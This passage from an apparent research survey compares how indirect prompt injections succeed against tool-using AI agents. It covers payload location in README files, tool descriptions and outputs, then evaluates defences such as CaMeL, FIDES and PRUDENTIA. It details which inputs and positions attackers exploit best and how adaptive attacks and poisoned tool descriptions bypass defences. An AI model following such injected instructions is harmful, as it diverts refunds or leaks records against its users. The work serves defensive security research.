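Tool descriptions and outputs are broad categories, and an output may contain anything from a web page to a calendar entry. To study these finer differences, Guo and colleagues moved a fixed payload among 36 inputs for 24 attacker goals. Nineteen of the inputs were in coding projects, 13 were in AgentDojo's simulated accounts and websites, and four were in workplace services (GitHub, Slack, the wiki Confluence and the issue tracker Jira). The researchers joined short tasks into 30 long ones so that each agent would read many inputs.

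Their main measure is the conditional ASR. They counted a payload as delivered if its exact text appeared in what the agent had retrieved.

In the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 followed the payload 2.6 times as often in a README or TODO file as in a code or data file. The table gives its conditional ASR by goal:

| Input | List every file | Add insecure database code | Copy the system's account file | Highest of four other goals |
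|---|---|---|---|---|
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The difference comes mostly from the first two goals, which resemble normal programming work. Developers use README and TODO files to tell others what to do, so such requests are more plausible there, which may be why GPT-5.4 followed them more often. But for one of the four other goals, writing a scholarship program that favours certain groups, GPT-5.4 complied in 10% of cases when the request was in a code file and never when it was in the README.

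The tool description beat every file by a wide margin. This agrees with Sakib and colleagues' finding that descriptions were the weaker input for GPT-5.4, although a tool's provider can write the description and a contributor to the project usually can't.

Guo and colleagues call these differences the "trust region effect", but they acknowledge inferring trust from behaviour without examining the models' internals. The pattern varied between models. In the simulated accounts and websites, GPT-4o followed 55% to 64% of payloads in web pages and reviews, compared with 19% to 36% in emails, depending on the task set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable through cloud documents and calendar entries.

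The most effective location may be hard to guess. When Guo and colleagues let GPT-5.4 choose one location for each attack in these tasks, 42% of the attacks succeeded. When they used a fixed ranking of inputs based on earlier success rates instead, 53% succeeded.

### Position and format within an input

Where the payload sits within an input can matter as well. Guo and colleagues placed it at the start, middle or end:

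| Tasks | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Workplace services | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Simulated accounts and websites | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

The paper concludes that placing the payload at the end is consistently the most effective, but a 0.4-point difference in coding is not evidence of that. The effect was clearest on GPT-4o, which was also more vulnerable to late payloads in AgentDojo's original tests.

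A tool's response often has several fields, such as a title, a description and a comment. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared attacks placed in different fields of the same response and found that those in later fields succeeded more often. They used software to generate 28 simulated services with 512 tools, then ran 87 long tasks on them. Attacks also succeeded substantially more often when tool outputs were in free text than when they were in structured formats such as JSON. Mou and colleagues suggest that structure helps the model identify where a piece of data begins and ends.

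A customer who writes to the support assistant can put a payload at the end of a ticket but cannot choose what the ticket tool prints after it. The retailer's developers control the order and format of the tool's response, so they could move customers' text away from the end. That might lower the success rate of a simple payload, but the evidence is too limited to treat it as protection.

### Ignored or refused

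When an attack fails after delivery, the agent has usually ignored it. Guo and colleagues sorted these failures by how the agent responded, in the tasks with simulated accounts and websites. GPT-4o neither followed nor mentioned the payload in 81.3% of the failures, tried and failed to carry it out in 18.0%, and explicitly refused in 0.7%. GPT-5.4 ignored the payload in 66.8% and refused in 33.2%.

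Refusals were also rare in a larger test, the *INFUSE* benchmark of command-line agents (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026). None of the 19 models refused in more than 1.0% of runs. This percentage is out of all runs, including those in which the attack succeeded or never reached the agent, so it is not comparable with the 33.2% for GPT-5.4.

A refusal can alert the employee using the support assistant that a ticket contains hostile text, but the employee gets no warning if the model ignores the payload. A model that ignored one payload may also not have recognised it as hostile, so the result gives little assurance about the next attack.

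### Early and late payloads

Studies disagree about whether a payload works better early in a task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* reports a steep decline for GPT-4o mini. The experiment used 20 tasks, each designed to need three tool calls, and put the payload in the output of one call at a time:

| Call containing the payload | ASR | Runs in which the agent read it | Successes among those runs |
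|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 |
| Second | 20% | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 |
| Third | 10% | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 |
| Fourth | 0% | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 1 |

Most of the decline came from failed delivery, because GPT-4o mini often had enough information after one call and answered without making a second. The conditional ASR also fell, from 67% for the first call to 29% for the third, but the third-call group had only seven runs, so chance could easily explain the difference.

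The same paper reports an ASR of 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 at every position. When the payload was in the first tool's output, Haiku called no tools in nine of the 20 runs, so it never saw the text. In the other 11 it used a tool and did not follow the payload, so only those 11 runs are evidence of resistance.

Guo and colleagues found no clear effect of reading order. They had GPT-5.4 read the four inputs of one workplace task in all 24 possible orders, for a total of 1,440 runs. The conditional attack success rate was 6.8% when the agent read the payload first, 3.5% when second, 5.4% when third and 4.9% when last, and the intervals overlapped.

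The two results are compatible, because one counts attempts in which the agent never read the payload and the other excludes them. But Guo and colleagues tested one task with a low success rate, so they could have missed a modest effect. Their evidence that the four inputs in this test differ is not much stronger, because even the intervals for the highest rate (6.9%, Slack) and the lowest (1.4%, Jira) overlap slightly.

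Mou and colleagues found that payloads worked better in earlier inputs. They compared the earliest input the agent would read with the second earliest and a random one. Unread payloads are a less likely explanation here, because they chose inputs that an agent had read during a run without an attack. Their tasks averaged about 16 steps, so an early payload had more steps left in which to influence the agent. They used only one type of payload for this comparison, and a different type might work better in later inputs. For example, an instruction to change the final report might work best just before the agent writes it.

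### Is one input the most dangerous in general?

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) tested ten open-weight models and found tool descriptions more dangerous than tool outputs for nine of them. Among models marketed for use as agents, attacks succeeded 53.3% of the time through descriptions and 6.7% through outputs. Among general-purpose models, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data, which is a simpler conclusion than Sakib and colleagues reached.

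Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek V3 appear in both studies. All three were more vulnerable through descriptions than through outputs in the tests by Syed and Yasaei, but the reverse was true in those by Sakib and colleagues. At least for these models, which input is more vulnerable depends on more than the model itself.

Differences between the attacks may explain the conflict. Syed and Yasaei kept the text identical when they moved it between a user's message and a tool, but they compared tool descriptions and outputs using two separate sets of attacks, with 50 cases for descriptions and 24 for outputs. The different wording could therefore account for part of the gap. The experiment by Sakib and colleagues avoids this problem but depends on a single main payload.

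Even when the payload stays the same, the input through which a model is more vulnerable can change with the task. Sakib and colleagues repeated their experiment outside AgentDojo, with 160 runs across four simple tasks and four models. Gemini 3 Flash was again more vulnerable through tool descriptions and GPT-4.1 through tool outputs. But Llama 3.3 70B, which had been more vulnerable through outputs in AgentDojo, was now more vulnerable through descriptions, with an attack success rate of 75% compared with 25% through outputs.

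In Syed and Yasaei's properly matched comparison, where the same tools were available in both conditions, text had more influence in the user's message than in a tool for eight of the ten models. The clearest exception was GPT-OSS 120B, where attacks succeeded 10.5 points more often through tools.

They also presented the hostile description as plain catalogue text for a tool that the model could not call. For the models promoted as agents, its success rate fell from 53.3% to 25.5%. Part of a description's influence may therefore come from the working tool attached to it, and a test that only pastes the text into the context would understate the risk.

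Results also vary with the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in a simple command-line agent and repeated them in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, with the same model, task and attack. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Part of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs, since each original success came from a single run. Some agents also performed poorly in the new software. GPT-4o mini completed only 20.5% of its users' tasks in Claude Code, so it may have been unable to complete the attacker's tasks either.

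### Would better attacks remove the differences?

A fixed payload can hide differences between inputs if it is too weak or too strong. The payload used by Guo and colleagues was too weak for the best models. Nearly every attack on them failed, so success rates could not differ much between inputs. In each of the three groups of tasks, the payload succeeded in at most 0.6% of cases against GPT-5.6, 1.6% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.6% against Claude Opus 5. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, it succeeded in 67.0% of coding cases.

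*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, would send a secret to an attacker who hid instructions in a web page's title, metadata, body or link text. The model did so in 96.7% of runs for metadata and 100% for the other three, rates too high to show much difference between locations. The setup favoured the attacker because the secret was already in the context and the system prompt was minimal.

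Success rates differed by location when Lan and colleagues made the attack harder by having the model split the secret into four parts and send each separately. They ranged from 60% for metadata to 90% for a title, depending partly on whether the link to the page used redirects. The near-perfect scores in the easier test were therefore weak evidence that the four locations were equally dangerous.

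Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write payloads and choose where to place them, rewarding it for successful attacks on GPT-4o. Without further training, its attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 33.3% of cases, while three standard payloads in the same locations never succeeded. The learned payload imitated the start of a user's message and restated the user's task, much like the role forgeries that Edelman and colleagues studied. The failure of a standard payload is therefore poor evidence that an input is safe.

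They also measured how much the text and the location each contributed against GPT-4o, with the payload always at the end of the input:

| Payload and input | New attacker goals | New user tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text, random input | 25.6% | 38.8% |
| Standard text, best available input from training | 34.7% | 77.1% |
| Learned text, same input | 62.7% | 81.8% |

Whether better text or a better input mattered more depended on the test. For goals that were absent from training, better text added 28 points and a better input added 9. For new user tasks, better text added 5 points and a better input added 38.

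Changing only the wording can also reorder models. Mou and colleagues tested six kinds of payload on seven models. GPT-5 had an ASR of 1.2% with one kind and 59.1% with another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the safest model against a payload disguised as an important message (23.1%) but the most vulnerable to one disguised as criteria for the model's reasoning (63.2%). Eleven of the 21 pairs of models swapped order between these two kinds of payload, a larger share than Sakib and colleagues found when they changed the input.

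None of these experiments shows whether the differences between inputs would persist against a determined attacker. Sakib and colleagues varied parts of their payload but tried the variants only in descriptions, and Guo and colleagues trained one attacker to use all the available inputs. A better test would optimise a separate payload for each input, with the same number of attempts, and compare the best results. That could show whether tool outputs can be as dangerous for GPT-5.4 as descriptions.

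## Which inputs do defences assume are safe?

Repeating the user's request reduced attacks through tool outputs but not through tool descriptions. Every defence likewise guards some inputs and treats others as safe. Researchers usually state which are which in the threat model, and the attack success rate (ASR) they report covers only attacks through the inputs the defence guards.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) calls the user's instruction the "absolute root of trust". A separate planning model reads only that instruction and the tools' definitions, and lists the calls the task needs. The agent then works normally, while software checks each call it proposes against the list and blocks any tool that is not on it. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the difference is harmless, as when a date is in another format.

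On the InjecAgent benchmark, PlanGuard cut the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%, even though Gong and Deng had told the agent to obey commands in tool results. It raised false alarms in only 1.49% of harmless cases. But InjecAgent puts every payload in a tool's response, which the planner never reads. If the refund provider put a hostile instruction in its tool's definition, the planner might add the attacker's call to the list of allowed calls, and the software would then approve it. The model that judges a call's arguments also reads the agent's reasoning, which a payload may have influenced, so isolating the planner does not fully protect that step.

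### Marking, training and filtering

Spotlighting marks the boundary between instructions and data, for example by putting delimiters around tool outputs or encoding them. The prompt explains how to treat the marked text, but the model still processes any instructions injected there and may follow them. Text outside the marks, such as a tool description, gets no protection. He et al., who proposed AttriGuard, ran four fixed attacks on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The mean attack success rate was 18.3% with spotlighting and 16.9% without it.

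Developers can also train the model to respect the boundary. Instruction-hierarchy training, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, teaches a model to follow the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict. StruQ and SecAlign, two related methods, train the model on examples of injected instructions. All three methods depend on the application to put each piece of text in the right place. If a provider's tool description arrives in a system message, the model has learned to prioritise it, so this training could make a poisoned description more effective.

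Training can also make a model less useful. With Llama 3 8B, He and colleagues found that StruQ and SecAlign stopped every attack in the banking and Slack tasks, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 35.3% to 17.6% with StruQ and 23.5% with SecAlign. A later method, MetaSecAlign, cut the attack success rate against Llama 3.3 70B to 0.8% and raised task completion from 59.8% to 78.3%. Most of that gain seems to come from fewer malformed tool calls, so it is poor evidence that training can make a model secure without making it less useful.

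A content filter inspects outside text before it enters the context. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected instructions, lowered the mean ASR on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.5%. The agent completed 54.3% of ordinary tasks with PromptArmor, compared with 57.6% when undefended. With PIGuard, a trained classifier, the ASR was similar, but the agent completed only 34.8% of the tasks. A filter protects only the inputs that developers send through it. If the retailer filtered only tool results, the refund tool's description and any notes loaded into the system prompt would bypass the filter.

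A tool filter has the model select the tools a task needs at the start, then withholds the rest. Costa and colleagues counted 20 successful injections with this filter and 152 without it. The filter doesn't block attacks that use a tool the task needs. For example, when an employee asks for a refund, the refund tool has to stay available, and an attacker can try to change the recipient through a hostile ticket.

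### Separating the plan from untrusted data

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, build on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. Like Brauchler's gatekeeper pattern, it separates a planner, which calls the tools, from a quarantined model that reads untrusted text. Software stores untrusted results in variables, which the planner can use by name without seeing their contents. To send a manager a summary of a customer's ticket, the planner would store the ticket in one variable, have the quarantined model write a summary into another, and pass the second variable to the email tool.

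In CaMeL, the plan cannot depend on tool results, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Hostile text in a ticket therefore cannot change the plan, though it can still affect the contents of a variable that the plan uses. Separate policies decide which data each tool may receive. This guarantee assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy and that hostile text comes only from data sources.

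He and colleagues recorded an attack success rate of 0% for CaMeL in all their fixed attacks. CaMeL completed 38.0% of ordinary tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 57.6% for the undefended agent, and 37.0% on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 59.8%. Under one attack, its average run on Gemini took 165 seconds, compared with 11 seconds without a defence.

FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner look inside a variable, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted. Before each tool call, software checks the labels against a policy. For a consequential action, such as a payment, the basic rule is

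ℓ<sub>*f*</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>1</sub> ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ<sub>*n*</sub> = trusted

Here ℓ<sub>*f*</sub> is the label of the decision to call the tool, and the others are the labels of its arguments. Developers can relax the rule for some arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for an email but allowing untrusted text in its body. A second rule, for secrecy, permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read the data in it.

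Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES's kind of label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> be two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect of the steps in a run. Then

if *d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub>, then *g*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> *g*(*d*<sub>2</sub>)

where =<sub>L</sub> means that an outsider would see no difference. The steps therefore cannot copy a secret to a place where an outsider can read it. The proof does not cover what an outsider can learn from which steps the agent takes. If the support assistant emails only customers with overdue accounts, the email itself reveals that an account is overdue. The guarantee does not extend to accuracy either, since a hostile email could still make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

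With its policy checks on, FIDES allowed no successful injections in AgentDojo. (The benchmark counted three, but the researchers inspected them and disagreed.) Without the checks, 21 succeeded, because the planner sometimes chose to read the hostile text. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
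| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovers some of the usefulness that the checks remove, and it recovers more with a better model. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks when using GPT-4o, and 16 points more when using OpenAI's o1.

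FIDES's result of zero successful attacks depends on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the labels matched the test's attacks exactly. The result is good evidence that FIDES enforces its labels, but a retailer would have to label its own fields without knowing which ones attackers will write to.

The next table compares the maps. The entries for spotlighting, training and filters describe typical use, since developers can apply them to other inputs.

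| Defence | Treated as safe | Treated as suspect | What the acting model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Everything outside the marks | Tool outputs | All text, with marks |
| Instruction-hierarchy training | Text in high-ranking roles | Text in low-ranking roles | All text |
| Content filter | Text that bypasses the filter | Outside content | Text that passes the filter |
| Tool filter | User's request, list of tools | Anything read later | All text, but fewer tools |
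| PlanGuard | User's request, tool definitions | Retrieved content | All text, but software checks its calls |
| AttriGuard | Everything except tool results | Tool results | All text, but a second run must support its calls |
| CaMeL | User, planner, tools | Data from outside sources | Names of variables |
| FIDES | User and system messages, tool descriptions, data labelled trusted | Data labelled untrusted | Trusted data and names of variables, unless it looks inside |

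### When a label is wrong

In FIDES, a wrong label can cause the policy check to allow an action it should block. Suppose the refund provider's tool description contains an instruction to send every refund to a new account. FIDES labels the list of tools as trusted and gives the model's output the combined label of its context. The resulting refund call is therefore also labelled trusted, and it passes the check even if the software enforces the policy perfectly.

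The secrecy rule in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* may not prevent leaks. It allows a tool to send data out if either the decision to do so was trusted or the recipients are allowed to read the data. A decision based on a poisoned description counts as trusted, so the agent could send customer records to a stranger. Requiring both conditions would block that message, but it would also stop an employee from sharing a record with someone new for a good reason.

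Text that an employee pastes into a request has the same effect, because FIDES labels user messages trusted by default. If an employee pastes in a customer's complaint, any instructions in it are labelled trusted, as if the employee had written them. Developers could label the pasted text separately, but only if the interface records where it came from.

If the assistant saves a note after reading a hostile ticket, and the software later loads that note into the system prompt without its label, the note becomes trusted and can authorise refunds in every later session. Costa and colleagues also discuss upgrading a document to trusted after an injection detector has passed it, but they warn that this would weaken the guarantee, since the label would then be only as reliable as the detector.

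### Asking the user to trust data

PRUDENTIA, the system in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, adds two features to FIDES. The planner has access to the labels and policies, so it can avoid reading untrusted text before an important action. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user could endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

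With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals across the tasks it completed (19.2 against 36.8).

These tests assume that people make the right decisions. A user who endorses an email without noticing a hostile item in it mislabels the whole message, and all ten actions can go ahead. Approving each action separately would give the user another chance to notice the item, but only if the user was still reading the approval requests.

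PRUDENTIA also stopped every attack on the web benchmark WASP without asking for approval, while attackers diverted the undefended agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. But the agent could do the user's tasks in WASP without reading the hostile text. The researchers labelled posts and issue descriptions untrusted and the rest of the page trusted. This labelling works for an attacker with an ordinary account, but a site owner who added a false form field, as in the *EIA* experiments, would be writing in the trusted part.

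### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Many real tasks do require the agent to act on what it reads. In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of 41 published defences cannot support such tasks. They built a benchmark, AgentPI, with 200 cases across banking, travel, office work and Slack. Each of its five attacks targets a different way in which a task can depend on data:

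| The user asks the agent to | The attacker tries to change |
|---|---|
| Use a named tool next | Which tool it calls |
| Copy a value, such as an amount, into a call | The value |
| Act only if a condition holds | Whether the condition seems to hold |
| Work something out, such as who paid the most | The conclusion |
| Follow instructions in a particular place | The instructions |

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on GPT-4o mini. Time and input tokens are relative to an agent with no defence.

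| Defence | How it works | Main finding | Time | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Little protection | 105% | 107% |
| Delimiters | Marks off outside text | Little protection, normal usefulness | 94% | 97% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords text before the model acts | Little protection, normal usefulness | 97% | 101% |
| Instruction | Adds a warning to the prompt | Little protection | 95% | 103% |
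| Tool filter | Withholds tools the task seems not to need | Early refusals reduce usefulness | 84% | 77% |
| Task Shield | Checks each action against the user's request | Slowest of the eight | 311% | 178% |
| MELON | Looks for tool calls that persist without the user's request | Stops only the most explicit attacks | 192% | 213% |
| Progent | Enforces rules about permitted calls | Stops only the most explicit attacks; completes under 30% of tasks | 79% | 104% |

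Progent and MELON cut the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly zero when the attacker tried to change the tool or exploit the user's permission to follow instructions. They gave little protection against the other three attacks, in which the agent makes a call the user could have wanted, but for the wrong reason or with the wrong value. For example, a rule that permits transfers cannot detect that a transfer was prompted by a false payment record. Progent ran faster than the undefended agent only because it refused many tasks early.

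The results come from one small model and 40 cases per attack, and the eight defences do not include CaMeL or FIDES. Labelling individual fields might have stopped the attack in which a transaction's description contradicts the account balance, because the planner could read the bank's own figure and leave the description unread in a variable. But if the user's condition depends on the untrusted text itself, FIDES can at best reduce the answer to yes or no. An attacker could then choose between the two actions the user had named but could not add a third.

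### Stronger attacks and uncovered inputs

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapt to each one. Their automated attacker used a lot of computing power to repeatedly propose a payload, observe the result and revise it. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The defences used special prompts, training, content filters or checks that rely on a secret the attacker does not know. Some were designed to stop injections, and others to stop users from getting harmful answers.

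Attacks succeeded against most of the defences in over 90% of cases, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for the majority. Against spotlighting and repeating the request, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to above 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, it rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks succeeded less often against PIGuard than against the other filters, at 71%. Against MELON, they succeeded in 76% of cases even when the attacker did not know how it worked, and in 95% when the attacker did.

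An adaptive attack can succeed less often when the attacker has fewer attempts. He et al. adapted this method and allowed 200 attempts on each of 61 cases, defeating MetaSecAlign in 24.6% of them. When they raised the limit to 500 on Gemini 2.5, the success rate against MELON rose from 82.0% to 90.2%, while the rate against AttriGuard did not change. Success rates for adaptive attacks should therefore be reported with the number of attempts allowed.

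Nasr and colleagues broke the injection defences through inputs those defences were meant to guard. In the earlier notation, they kept the attacker's input *x* fixed and got closer to *V*({*x*}), the best possible success rate. An attack through a tool description instead adds an input to *W*, the set of inputs the attacker can write to. If the defence never examines descriptions, this attack may need no optimisation.

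The two failures need different repairs. Testing a filter against more inventive emails may improve it, but will not help it catch an attack in a tool description it never checks. Extending the filter to descriptions lets it check them, but does not make it better at catching inventive emails. With CaMeL, by contrast, a more cleverly worded email should not change the plan, because the planner never reads the email, but even a crude instruction in a trusted tool description might.

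### Can a defence distrust everything?

Developers can reply that no defence can distrust everything and remain useful. An agent has to accept somebody's request, and it cannot use a tool without a description of what the tool does. Distrust also measurably limits what an agent can do. When Costa and colleagues tested a planner that could never read a variable's contents, no injection succeeded even without policy checks, but the planner completed only 38% to 57% of tasks, depending on the task set.

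This is a good argument for trusting some inputs, but not for trusting by default an input that someone outside the organisation can write to. The retailer could write its own description of the refund tool, which would give the model the same information without letting the provider control the text. It could also give employees a separate box for customers' words and label its contents untrusted. With both changes, the assistant could still read complaints and issue ordinary refunds.

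The reply is strongest when the user hands over the whole decision, as with the shared to-do lists that He and colleagues excluded. Their test left out 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, either because the user made such a request or because the attack only changed text. They kept cases of partial delegation. If a user asks the agent to email Alice when a page is in English and Bob otherwise, the page's language may legitimately determine which of them gets the email, but an email to Carol is still an attack. Full delegation sets no such limit, so the retailer would need one outside the model, such as a cap on each refund or an employee's approval.
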